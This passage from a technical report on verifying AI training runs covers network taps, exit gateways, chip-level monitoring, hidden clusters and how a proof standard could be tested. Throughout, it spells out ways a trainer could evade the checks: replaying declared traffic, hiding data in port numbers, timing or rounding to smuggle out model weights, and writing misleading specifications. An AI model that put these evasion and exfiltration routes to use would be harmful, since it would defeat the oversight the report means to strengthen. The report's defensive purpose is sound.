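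### Why the bytes are hard to predict

The example assumes that the message is a plain copy of the layer's output. Real messages come from NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs. The order of bytes in these messages is not a stable public standard and varies with the buffer size, the number of threads and the algorithm NCCL selects.

Some numbers on the cables also don't appear in any of the trainer's trees. If four machines add up the gradients 1, 2, 3 and 4 by passing a running total around a ring, the cables carry 1, 3, 6 and 10. A tree of finished gradients contains only the 10. To check the 3 and the 6, the program needs the order of the machines and has to repeat each addition with the chips' rounding.

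The network adds packet numbers and checksums that the tap must remove before hashing. The trainer's software also decides at startup which connection carries which data, so the auditor needs an independent way to check that assignment. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the anchor publish its own list of connections and that the auditor reject the run if the lists differ. They compare three ways to fix the format:

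| Method | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Patched library | A modified NCCL sends bytes in a documented order | Volunteers or a public body to update the patch as NCCL changes |
| Shim | A small signed program between NCCL and the network card makes a copy in a standard order for the anchor to hash | The shim's integrity, plus some extra memory traffic |
| Vendor-supported mode | NCCL gets an official setting with a documented format | Nvidia's cooperation |

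They consider all three equally secure, but that is doubtful for the shim. The shim runs on the trainer's machines, and if the anchor hashes the shim's copy of a message instead of the bytes on the cable, a trainer who tampers with the shim could send one message and record another. With a patched library, the tap still hashes what crosses the cable, so tampering would produce a mismatch. The patched library is therefore the better choice for a first trial.

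The format problem would be solved if two independently written programs could both compute the tap's root from the same training step, throughout a run and after an NCCL update. *Network Traffic Hashing*, a lab report by the engineering company Amodo Design, also names a reproducible definition of what to hash as the most important open question.

### Keeping up with the cables

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call for an open tap with a formally verified circuit and tamper-evident packaging that hashes at least 400 gigabits per second. Amodo Design tried to reach this speed with off-the-shelf parts. A server with a 32-core processor kept up with a 400-gigabit link when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but lost packets at 512 bytes and below. Nvidia's BlueField-3, the kind of card that the attested version needs, reached only about 162 gigabits per second.

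The server performed best with keyed fingerprints, which don't suit this design well. The trainer would need the key to prove anything about the record, and could then look for a different message with the same fingerprint. BLAKE3, an ordinary cryptographic hash, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes, and the tests didn't include SHA-256.

A reconfigurable chip (FPGA) on each link would probably be better than a server. Cankaya estimates that hashing 400 gigabits per second would use less than a quarter of a mid-range chip costing about $4,000. Amodo Design has not yet tested one. Data centres already use 800-gigabit links, and 1.6-terabit links are arriving this year, so a tap that only just met the target would soon be too slow.

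The number of links is a bigger problem than their speed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the traffic between machines at several hundred gigabytes per second for a whole cluster, but Cankaya counts 256 links of 400 gigabits per second in a unit of just 256 GPUs, enough to carry 12,800 gigabytes per second. With a $5,000 chip on each link, the taps would add $1.28 million to a unit that costs about $12 million. If one chip could serve four links, the taps would add $320,000.

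Cankaya proposes recording a sample instead. Splitters divert 5 or 10 percent of the light from every link, and an optical switch connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. This would capture about 0.01 percent of the traffic for around $25,000 per unit. As with random checks of training steps, 460 captures give a 99 percent chance of catching a hidden job that produces 1 percent of the traffic. The splitters need single-mode fibre, because the cheaper multimode fibre used for many short links usually has too little light to spare.

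Sampling would also change the protocol. A recorder that captures only 0.01 percent of the traffic will rarely have the message containing a number that the auditor's seed selects, so the auditor would have to start from the captured messages and demand proofs about those.

### Guarding the exits

Much less data crosses a site's outer boundary than moves between the machines inside, so recording it there is far cheaper. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) describes a gateway that fingerprints what enters and leaves the data centre, but not the internal traffic. The gateway therefore can't prevent a hidden run, but it is meant to stop the trainer from getting the results out.

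Hashing the outgoing data would not be enough, because a sender can hide messages in details that nobody checks. For example, a client that chooses between port numbers 5000 and 5001 sends one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections per second. The gateway therefore does three things:

1. It overwrites free fields, such as port numbers, with random values. The trainer and the auditor each commit to a number before revealing it, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
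2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the sender can't encode messages in their timing.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the auditor.

Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's hardware sends, and each side can check that copy with its own equipment. The gateway therefore doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues prefer this to certifying such a processor, because they know of no single technique that can rule out tampering by a highly capable state.

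The auditor picks hashes at random from the record. The trainer sends the data behind them to a sealed facility, which repeats the computation. With 3,200 picks, the auditor has a 96 percent chance of catching a trainer who misreported 0.1 percent of the records.

The gateway has not been built, so the results are estimates. For a site where 100,000 GPUs answer users' questions, the trainer would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1 percent of the site's cost.

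The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If the audit tolerates small rounding differences, a trainer can hide about 0.1 bit in each token. With 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact repetition would close most of this leak. A site that only trains models doesn't send out a constant stream of answers, so an auditor could limit its outgoing traffic much more tightly.

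The gateway also has to be the only way for data to leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) warns that taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. An extra cable or a hidden radio would defeat them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the tap cables and everyone who enters the building, along with sensors for suspicious radio or sound signals.

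### Traffic inside a machine

Neither form of network anchor covers NVLink, the short copper connections that Nvidia GPUs in the same machine use to exchange data. In tensor parallelism, the partial sums for every layer usually travel over NVLink. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes per second and traffic between chips at terabytes per second, and says tapping individual chips would be very difficult.

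The network anchor shows which numbers crossed the cables but not which chips computed them. A trainer could therefore compute the legal run on a hidden cluster, replay its messages over the monitored cables, and use the monitored GPUs for other work that stays within single machines.

How much the trainer could do this way depends on how many chips can exchange data without it passing a tap. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one rack. At the speed of an H100 in ordinary training, 72 GPUs would take about ten years to perform 10²⁵ operations, though they could fine-tune or run a large model. A Google pod can connect more than 9,000 TPU chips. Cankaya notes that if the taps covered only the links between pods, an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without its data passing a tap.

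Copper signals can't be split passively like light. The maker of the NVLink switch chips could add an output that copies a sample of the traffic. The makers of retimers, which clean up signals on long copper links, could do the same in their chips, with a delay of about 60 nanoseconds or more per hop. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

A cruder remedy is to limit the bandwidth between small groups of chips so that they can't train a large model together. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* found in experiments that such limits affect training and inference differently. The limits would therefore suit a cluster that its owner has declared for inference only, but not one declared for training, which needs the bandwidth.

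Coverage inside a machine would be good enough if an auditor could pick any exchange between two GPUs at random and check it against a fingerprint the trainer couldn't have forged, without noticeably slowing the run.

### Monitoring from the chip itself

Monitoring inside a machine can also be built into the hardware. Nvidia's H100 already supports trusted execution, with keys fused into the chip at manufacture and signed reports about its firmware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would like such a GPU to fingerprint its own NVLink traffic, but find that the current version lacks both the interface and the speed to do so.

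Two other proposals need new hardware. A memory-monitoring chiplet is a small extra chip that observes the data moving between a GPU and its memory. A guarantee processor sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. It could count operations directly, and it would erase its secrets if someone broke into the enclosure.

| | Maturity | Who must cooperate | Lead time |
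|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution on the GPU | On sale for cloud computing; not yet secure enough for governance | The GPU vendor | Low-overhead encryption between GPUs probably needs Nvidia's Rubin generation or later |
| Memory-monitoring chiplet | Proposal | Memory and GPU makers | Six to ten years |
| Guarantee processor | Proposal | AI chip makers, though the processor's own design could be open | Five and a half to eight years |

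Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that any custom verification chip would take six to ten years, including certification and installation across clusters. They expect a deployable proof of concept of their own design in about three years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a similar estimate for on-chip metering, a function that guarantee processors could provide. Development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment would take four more. So for the next few years, trusted execution on the GPU is the only chip-level option, and it leaves the auditor dependent on the vendor's keys.

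### How much computation could stay hidden?

An auditor can compare the time the chips had with the time the declared work needed, even without a record of what happens inside each machine. Suppose a declared step takes 1 second when the trainer repeats it on the same machines under observation, but the taps' timestamps show a new step only every 1.05 seconds. Then 0.05/1.05, or 4.8 percent, of the run's time is unexplained, which is just over four days of a 90-day run.

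That doesn't yet limit hidden computation, because chips don't work at full speed even during a declared step. If the declared run uses 40 percent of their arithmetic capacity, the other 60 percent could in theory do one and a half times as much hidden work as declared work. In practice, the hidden work would compete for memory and slow the declared run down. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't calculate how much hidden work would fit, and Cankaya and colleagues leave this kind of accounting outside their design.

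Electrical measurements might help an auditor check whether the chips performed the proved run. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and non-AI work, including training hidden on a GPU that was supposed to be serving a model. Detecting a second training job hidden behind a declared one is probably harder, since both draw current in similar ways.

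A regulator should set the limit on unaccounted-for computation as a number of operations. If the legal threshold is 10²⁵ operations, an auditor might require evidence that at most 10²⁴ are unaccounted for. The method would have to still work when testers deliberately fill the gaps in a real run with other work.

### Clusters that nobody has declared

None of these methods helps with a cluster that the auditor doesn't know exists. Its owner makes no claims about it, so there is no proof to check. The owner can also use the cluster to produce trained starting weights or synthetic data for a declared run.

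Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that as a violation takes less computation, finding hidden chips is the first part of an international agreement to fail. They report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly the size of a cluster with 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster just below that size, running at 40 percent of top speed, would need about four weeks for 10²⁵ operations.

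A chip register would keep new chips out of undeclared sites by tracking each one from the factory to a declared site. This is practical because TSMC makes almost all advanced chips and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. But the register would miss chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

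Power monitoring can point to suspicious buildings. Ansari rates it as ready for coarse detection, but power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, for example, a climate simulation. Inspectors can examine the machines only once they know where to look, and they can't monitor every site continuously. Whistleblowers may reveal what meters and satellites don't detect, but a small site has fewer employees who could talk.

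States that may want an agreement later could start registering chips before training proofs are ready, because inspectors may have to find every unregistered chip sold in the meantime.

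## Which current training methods do the designs not yet cover?

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues covers the pre-training of dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. A developer of mixture-of-experts models therefore could not use it for any part of a training run. A developer of dense models could use it for pre-training, but may use a fifth or more of its computation for reinforcement learning, which the design does not cover.

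### How much training this leaves out

The design's cost estimates are based on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024. Many later large models use a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only some of the model's weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights, and Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its roughly one trillion weights for each token. Most leading laboratories keep their architectures secret, so there is no reliable figure for the share of the largest training runs that use dense models.

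The evidence on reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones, is better. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts about 1.4 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning in one developer's full pipeline, or 17 percent of the total excluding offline data generation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million weights to 28 percent for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not hold for the largest ones.

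According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more computation than pre-training the base model. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe the laboratories as "laser focused" on scaling up reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose pre-training partly because it was still the largest single block of computation, but that may soon change.

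Reinforcement learning also takes a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their top speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent in pre-training. At the midpoints, each operation takes twice as long in reinforcement learning, so a fifth of the operations would take a third of the time. The lower speed also leaves more room for hidden work. At 12.5 percent of top speed, the idle capacity is seven times what the declared run uses, compared with three times at 25 percent.

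### Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, the training specification can list every matrix multiplication before the run starts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert layer has a small network, the router, that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The weights used to process a token therefore depend on the data and on the model's current state.

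Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer commit at every step to a Merkle root of the routing, which records the chosen experts for each token. The proof must then show that these experts really had the highest scores. One way to do this comes from *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, which describes a whole-number version of DeepSeek-V3. The trainer supplies the scores in sorted order and proves that the sorted list contains the same numbers as the original. Suppose the scores are 2, 3 and 1, and the random number is 10:

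- original order: (10 − 2) · (10 − 3) · (10 − 1) = 504
- sorted order: (10 − 3) · (10 − 2) · (10 − 1) = 504

If the trainer had changed the 3 to a 4, the second product would be 432. Another check confirms that the list is in order, and the experts at the top are the right ones.

The specification needs a rule for when two experts' scores tie, such as choosing the lower-numbered expert. BF16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so scores of 0.5003 and 0.5010 both become 0.5. Ties are rare, but a step with four million tokens and 60 expert layers makes 240 million routing decisions, so some will occur. If the trainer combines each score with the expert's number before sorting, no two entries are equal and the same proof covers ties.

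Routing also makes approximate proofs riskier. In a dense model, a small rounding difference usually changes the output only a little. In a model with routing, it can send a token to a different expert, so a proof about a whole-number copy of the model may cover different experts from the ones the chips used. The DeepSeek-V3 conversion has this weakness. It also enlarged the model from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes, and its published timings cover only separate components of inference, not training.

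The specification must also include any extra loss terms that stop the router from overusing a few experts. Because the experts sit on different chips, the routing determines which bytes cross each cable. This makes it harder to match the network record to the trainer's numbers. Repeatability is less of a problem, since exchanging tokens between chips gave identical results at every size Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested.

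They expect the cost of a proof to follow the weights that are active for each token. In Kimi K2, a token goes to eight experts, each 2,048 numbers wide inside. Checking one output of an expert layer's last multiplication therefore takes

8 × 2,048 = 16,384 products,

compared with 53,248 in the much wider layers of Llama 3.1 405B. The experts that the token skipped add nothing except their scores.

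This reasoning works for a layer's outputs but is less convincing for the weight updates, because over a whole batch nearly every expert receives some tokens and changes. If an auditor checked 4,605 numbers in each expert's matrices, the work would grow with the total number of experts. Spreading 4,605 checks across all the experts in a 256-expert layer would take less work, but if 1 percent of one expert's numbers were wrong, the auditor would have an 84 percent chance of missing every error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave the choice of sampling scheme open.

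A small model with eight experts, two of them used for each token, would be enough for a first demonstration. The trainer would prove a complete training step in the chips' own arithmetic, on data chosen to include ties between experts' scores. The proof should fail if the trainer sends even one token to its third-ranked expert or breaks a tie incorrectly.

### Reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the trainer can commit to the whole dataset before the run, but in reinforcement learning the trainer can commit only to the tasks and the rules for turning them into training data, because the model generates that data during the run. The model produces several answers (called rollouts) to each task, and each answer receives a reward. The optimiser then makes the better answers more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch.

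Existing proofs of fine-tuning, such as VeriLoRA by Liao and colleagues, start from given examples and skip this part. For reinforcement learning, the trainer would also have to commit to the following:

| Item | When | What the trainer could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and reward rule | Before the run | Change the goal after seeing the results |
| Sampling seeds and settings | Before the run | Retry until the model writes a desired text |
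| Reference model | Before the run | Pull the model towards an undeclared one |
| Answers, and the weights that produced them | Before each update | Insert texts from elsewhere |
| Rewards | Before each update | Reward the wrong answers |

If the model gives the next token "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "4" if the number is below 0.6. The seed determines which number is drawn, so an auditor with the same weights, seed and bit-exact software gets the same text. As with the noise in VeriDP, the trainer shouldn't be able to choose the seed alone.

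A check that takes less computation already exists for networks in which strangers contribute answers. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a four-byte sketch of the model's 32 largest internal values for each token, with tolerances for different hardware. The sketch is meant to detect answers from an outdated or altered checkpoint, but it can't by itself prove that the model wrote the text. Someone could write the answer by other means, run it through the right checkpoint and record the correct values, so the proof must also link each token to the seed.

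The reference model is a frozen copy, usually from just before reinforcement learning began. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the usual goal, which is to maximise the average of

reward − β · (distance from the reference model)

where the reward is 1 or 0 and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away. The proof of pre-training can already cover this copy, and the new specification then only has to refer to it.

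Some methods, such as Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), have the model answer the same question several times and compare the answers. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so two are 0.5 above average and two are 0.5 below. If the trainer secretly dropped the two failures, the remaining answers would both be average and the model would learn nothing from them. The trainer must therefore commit to the whole group before calculating the update. Many programs also ignore a token once its probability has changed too much since the model generated it, so the record must include the original probability.

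A limit on computation must count the operations used to generate answers as well as those used to train on them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) estimates two operations per weight for each generated token and six more for training on it. If the trainer generates four answers of equal length and trains on one, the total per trained token is 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per weight. A counter that covered only the updates would miss more than half of that total. In pre-training, the counter can take a fixed number of tokens per step from the specification, but generated answers vary in length, so it has to take the number of tokens from the record.

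### Why mathematics and code come first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards what people prefer, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks such as mathematics and programming. With verifiable rewards, a short program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend verifiable rewards as the first target because the reward rule can be written directly into the specification, leaving no second model to verify.

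A program that fails a one-second time limit on a slow machine may pass on a fast one, so tests of code should limit the number of instructions executed instead. Programs that read the clock or draw random numbers need fixed values for both. A zkVM could then prove the test run. The proof would not show that the tests were good, and a model that learned to exploit a faulty test would still have a valid training record.

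A convincing demonstration would train a small model on arithmetic problems for several consecutive steps and prove the whole cycle, from the seed through the answers and rewards to the new weights. The proof should fail if someone replaces one answer, reverses one reward or leaves one failed answer out of its group.

Tool use is harder because part of the training data comes from outside the model. An agent may search the web and act on what it reads, and the page may have changed by the time of the audit. The trainer can record and commit to every response, but that doesn't show that the website sent it. If the tool is a database or a simulated computer, the trainer can commit to its starting state and repeat the session from there. Live services would have to sign their responses, or a device outside the trainer's control would have to record them as they arrive. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*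 predicts that tool use will raise the share of computation spent on reinforcement learning, so regulators can't treat it as a rare exception.

Verification of tool use would succeed if a verifier could repeat a hundred sessions in a sealed copy of the environment and get exactly the recorded response every time. The verifier would also have to reject a session in which the trainer had invented a single search result.

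### Proving a reward model's scores

When the reward comes from a trained model, the auditor needs to know that the declared model produced each score. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. On one A100, a complete proof took from 49.8 seconds for the smallest model to 206.1 seconds for the largest with a text of 512 tokens. Three quarters of the longer time was spent linking the calculation to the committed weights. An auditor can check a proof in 2 to 5 seconds.

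At that speed, proving every reward in a training step with 4,096 answers would take almost ten days on one A100 with the largest model, so an auditor would have to pick a sample. The tests also stopped at 1,024 tokens, while models that reason at length can write far more.

The proof covers a whole-number version of the reward model. This version and the original ranked pairs of answers the same way in 93.5 to 99 percent of cases, with the lowest agreement on the longest texts. A trainer could remove this mismatch by using the whole-number version to compute the rewards used in training. This would give up much less than training in whole numbers, because the reward model stays frozen and needs no backward pass.

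Liao and colleagues' proof does not cover the conversion of the text into the numbers that enter the model. Unless a further proof covers this step, a trainer could present a good score for one answer as the score for another. They also do not claim that the reward model is fair or hard to exploit. To be useful for verifying training, the next version should cover every step from the committed text to the reward that the optimiser used.

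### Training across several sites

Some training runs now span several data centres, which may belong to different companies or be in different countries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that the auditor can observe every link between machines, and list the case of several owners as an open problem.

Suppose site A sends a gradient to site B, and each site has a tap that fingerprints the message and is trusted by that site's auditor. If the two fingerprints differ, one of the taps may be faulty, or someone may have altered the message on the way. With only two sites, a majority vote can't resolve the disagreement. Repeating the step bit for bit would show which message was correct, but site A may not want site B's auditor to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof from site A could show which message was correct without revealing the data.

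Clocks at distant sites differ and messages arrive late, so it's better to order the records by training step and sender than by time. The owners must also agree in advance on what happens when a site drops out, since a site that has cheated could otherwise disconnect before the auditor asks for proofs. A compute limit has to apply to the whole model, because two sites that each perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations would each be below a limit of 10²⁵ but together exceed it.

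A fair trial would involve two organisations with separate auditors, a small shared model and an unreliable connection. In some runs, testers would alter a message at one site. Both auditors should reach the same verdict and correctly identify that site, without receiving each other's data.

### 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

Developers increasingly train with 8-bit and even 4-bit floating-point numbers because chips process them faster. Using fewer bits also makes the multiplications easier to prove. Two 8-bit numbers have only 65,536 possible combinations, so a table can hold every product. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, looking up a value in a table of that size takes about 15 constraints, compared with 30 to 50 for a 16-bit multiplication.

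The saving is limited because chips still add the products at higher precision. If each addition takes 40 to 60 constraints, the total would fall from about 90 to between 55 and 75. The order of addition would still matter as much. Training in whole numbers would avoid this.

Very short formats also bring a new complication. They cover such a small range that a block of numbers usually shares a scale. Suppose a 4-bit format can store 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the scale is the largest number in the block divided by 6:

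| Block | Scale | Stored as | Read back as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2 | 2 | 6, 1.5, 1 | 12, 3, 2 |
| 36, 3, 2 | 6 | 6, 0.5, 0.5 | 36, 3, 3 |

Changing the first number from 12 to 36 turns the 2 into a 3. A proof that checks one number therefore has to include the whole block and show that the trainer used the right scale. Some training programs round at random to avoid a consistent bias, in which case the trainer also has to commit to the seed for the rounding.

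Nobody has measured whether the savings outweigh the extra checks. Researchers could find out by proving the same matrix multiplication in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, with scales and rounding that match the chip exactly, and comparing the GPU time.

### From training code to a specification

Developers write their training programs in the software libraries PyTorch or JAX and would rather not describe every operation again by hand. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call for a converter that would record the operations of the forward and backward pass, translate each into the vocabulary of the specification, and add the optimiser and the communication between chips. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies ReLU, the converter would list one multiplication and one ReLU for the forward pass, and the derivative of ReLU and two more multiplications for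 the backward pass.

The designs require the converter to cover the operations that frontier developers use, give the same specification for programs that do the same thing, and stop with an error when it meets an operation it doesn't support. No converter can identify every pair of equivalent programs, so in practice the second requirement would apply only to a fixed list of harmless changes, such as renaming variables.

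One argument is that a faulty converter can hurt only honest trainers. Suppose the program uses the activation function SiLU, but the converter writes GELU into the specification. For an input of 1, the chips produce 0.731, while the specification requires 0.841. The proof fails, and the trainer has to find the mistake. A dishonest trainer gains nothing, because the auditor never relies on the converter and checks the proof only against the committed specification.

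The argument holds when a mistake changes a number that the proof checks, but some mistakes don't. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. Doing this for the whole model takes about eight operations per weight and token instead of six, but doesn't change the results. If the converter leaves out the repeated work, the proof still passes, but the running total of operations is a quarter too low. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would appear as 9 × 10²⁴, just below the European threshold. If the rule counts repeated work, that total is false even though the proof is valid.

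A trainer can also write a specification that matches the run exactly but is misleading. For example, the design enforces a ban on reinforcement learning by inspecting the listed operations. But with rewards of 1 and 0, the simplest form of reinforcement learning makes the same update as ordinary training on the correct answers. A trainer could generate answers on other machines, keep the correct ones and commit to them as ordinary text. Every number would match, and the list would contain no forbidden operation. The auditor would see nothing unusual, because they see only a hash of the specification.

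Finally, the proof protects only what its equations cover. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that the soundness of a training proof depends on the complete set of relations it encodes, and treats a false specification, with altered learning rates or undeclared data, as an attack in itself. In *VRMaaS*, an ordinary proof of a model's calculation remained valid after Liao and colleagues swapped the request, the model commitment, the configuration or any of three other items, because the proof did not cover them.

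Converter errors therefore don't invalidate the claim that the run followed the committed specification, but they can make claims derived from that specification false, such as a compute total. Those derived claims require an independent check of the converter or its output. A good first test would have two teams write converters separately and run them on the same public training program. Both converters should produce the same hash. Testers would then plant errors in the program and the specification, including repeated work that changes no results. Every error should stop the conversion, make the proof fail or show up in the compute total.

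## What would a standard have to specify, and how would a system be tested against it?

Nobody has written a standard for proofs of training. A published design explains how such a proof could work, but a standard must be precise enough for two teams to independently build a trainer's program and an auditor's program that work together. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is inconsistent on one detail that a standard would have to specify. It first hashes the training specification, the dataset and the initial weights together in that order, but later puts the weights before the dataset. Either order is secure, but if the trainer used one and the auditor the other, they would get different hashes for the same run, and an honest trainer would fail the first check.

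The description of the network anchor also varies. In one place the anchor builds a Merkle tree with SHA-256, which anyone with the traffic can recompute, and in another it computes a fingerprint that depends on a secret key. Two teams working carefully from the same paper could therefore build incompatible devices.

### What both teams need to know

The paper includes a draft format for the training specification, with fields for the layers, the optimiser, the order of the data, the number formats, the communication between chips and the random seeds. It accepts any file type with equivalent fields, which is too loose, because a hash changes with every byte. These two lines mean the same thing but have different hashes:

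```
{"layers": 2, "rate": 0.5}
{"rate": 0.5, "layers": 2}
```

A standard therefore has to allow exactly one sequence of bytes for each specification.

Some fields name a product when they should define a calculation. One records the version of the attention program, and another the identifier of an Nvidia matrix multiplication routine. A second team can't work out the order of addition from either, so the standard would have to specify the order and supply worked answers, such as the earlier example in which 256, 1 and 1 add up to 256 or 258 in BF16.

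A standard must specify the random choice of checks just as precisely. Suppose the program turns the auditor's seed into choices by hashing it with the step and layer numbers. If it joins the numbers without a separator, "123" could mean step 1, layer 23 or step 12, layer 3, and the two choices are no longer independent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore require numbers of fixed length and a separate label for each purpose. They warn that the detection rates in their theorem don't apply to software without these features.

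| Item | What the standard has to fix |
|---|---|
| Claims | The exact wording, where a count begins and what it includes |
| Training specification | The permitted operations and a single way to write them down |
| Arithmetic | Rounding, order of addition and treatment of very small numbers, with worked answers |
| Hashes | The functions, the shape of each tree and the order of the inputs |
| Random checks | How a seed becomes a list of steps, layers and numbers |
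| Security level | Separate limits for broken cryptography and for violations that the sample misses |
| Failures | Deadlines, what counts as a failure and how a trainer can appeal |
| Versions | Which version applies to a run, and what happens if someone finds a flaw in it |

The security level should include the attacker's computing budget. With a 256-bit hash, an attacker who computes 2⁶⁴ hashes has about a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. With 2⁸⁰ hashes, the chance rises to about 2⁻⁹⁶. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the error of their inner proofs also grows with the square of the attacker's effort, and they have not yet added up the losses for the complete system.

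Missing, late and abandoned proofs must count as failures, for the reasons given in the discussion of spot checks. But a failure can come from a bug in the auditor's program, so a fair appeal would run the same challenge through a second, independently written program.

Versions matter because a flaw may be discovered years after a training run. The trainer can make a new proof only for steps whose data it still has, so the standard must specify how long to keep that data.

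### Runs that must pass and runs that must fail

Testing can begin with small pieces. Both teams receive the same specification, seed and matrices and must produce the same hashes, list of checks and rounded results. Complete runs come next. Some of the honest runs should include interruptions that happen on real clusters, such as a failed chip, a restart from a checkpoint or a lost connection, because a system that can verify only uninterrupted runs would be of little use.

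Testers then plant violations of different sizes and compare the detection rate with the predicted one. For 1,000 full checks of a 100,000-step run, a hundred trials should come out roughly like this:

| Bad steps planted | Expected detections in 100 trials | Normal range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1–9 |
| 100 | 63 | 54–73 |
| 250 | 92 | 86–97 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99–100 |

If testers plant 100 bad steps and the system detects them in only 40 trials, either the choice of steps isn't random or some checks fail to detect the violation. A detection rate far above the prediction is also suspicious, because the testers may have left a trace, such as an unusually slow step, that a real cheater would avoid.

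For these trials, testers can record one training run and audit it repeatedly with new seeds instead of training a hundred times. They can make most of the comparisons directly on the recorded numbers and need complete zero-knowledge proofs only for a smaller sample. The system's developers should not know in advance which violations the testers will plant.

A second laboratory should then write its own checking program from the text of the standard alone. Each laboratory's program must accept the other's honest proofs and reject its altered ones. But two programs that share a library can share its mistakes. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes Plonky3, a toolkit that several zkVMs rely on, and warns that one wrong multiplication in such a component silently invalidates every proof.

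Comparing how much time and memory proof systems need requires shared benchmarks, which Xia and colleagues include in their research agenda. In their survey, they had to infer one system's input length from the size of its matrices because its developers had not stated it. A useful benchmark would fix the model, batch, number format and security level, and count the time for commitments as well as for the proof. It should also report peak memory, since even a fast prover is unusable if it needs more memory than the available chips have.

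### How many honest runs are enough?

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that a system falsely accuses at most 1 percent of honest trainers. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n runs would be 0.99ⁿ. The regulator needs this to be at most 5 percent:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The regulator can reach its conclusion after 299 honest runs without a false alarm. If one false alarm occurs, it needs 473 runs in total.

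Even a good system could fail this test. One that falsely accuses 1 honest trainer in 1,000 would get through 299 runs without an alarm only 74 percent of the time. The regulator should therefore decide before the test how many extra runs to allow after an alarm. Otherwise a developer could keep adding runs until the results looked good.

Nobody can afford 299 frontier runs, so most of the evidence has to come from small runs, which contain few hardware errors. If each test run used eight chips for ten hours, all 299 would take 23,920 chip-hours. At the error rates that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, they would contain between zero and three silent errors in total, while a single run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would contain 100 to 1,000. Testers would learn almost nothing from these runs alone about silent errors, the most likely cause of false alarms, so they would have to inject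 faults in patterns measured on real chips.

Testers could also count checks instead of runs. If an audit consists of 1,000 checks and is allowed to raise a false alarm in 1 percent of honest runs, each check can fail about once in 100,000 times. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 300,000 checks of honest runs without an alarm, which a few long runs could supply. But the checks must be reasonably independent, and they would not be if, for example, a bug specific to one chip model affected all of that model's checks and no others.

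### Bugs that let false proofs through

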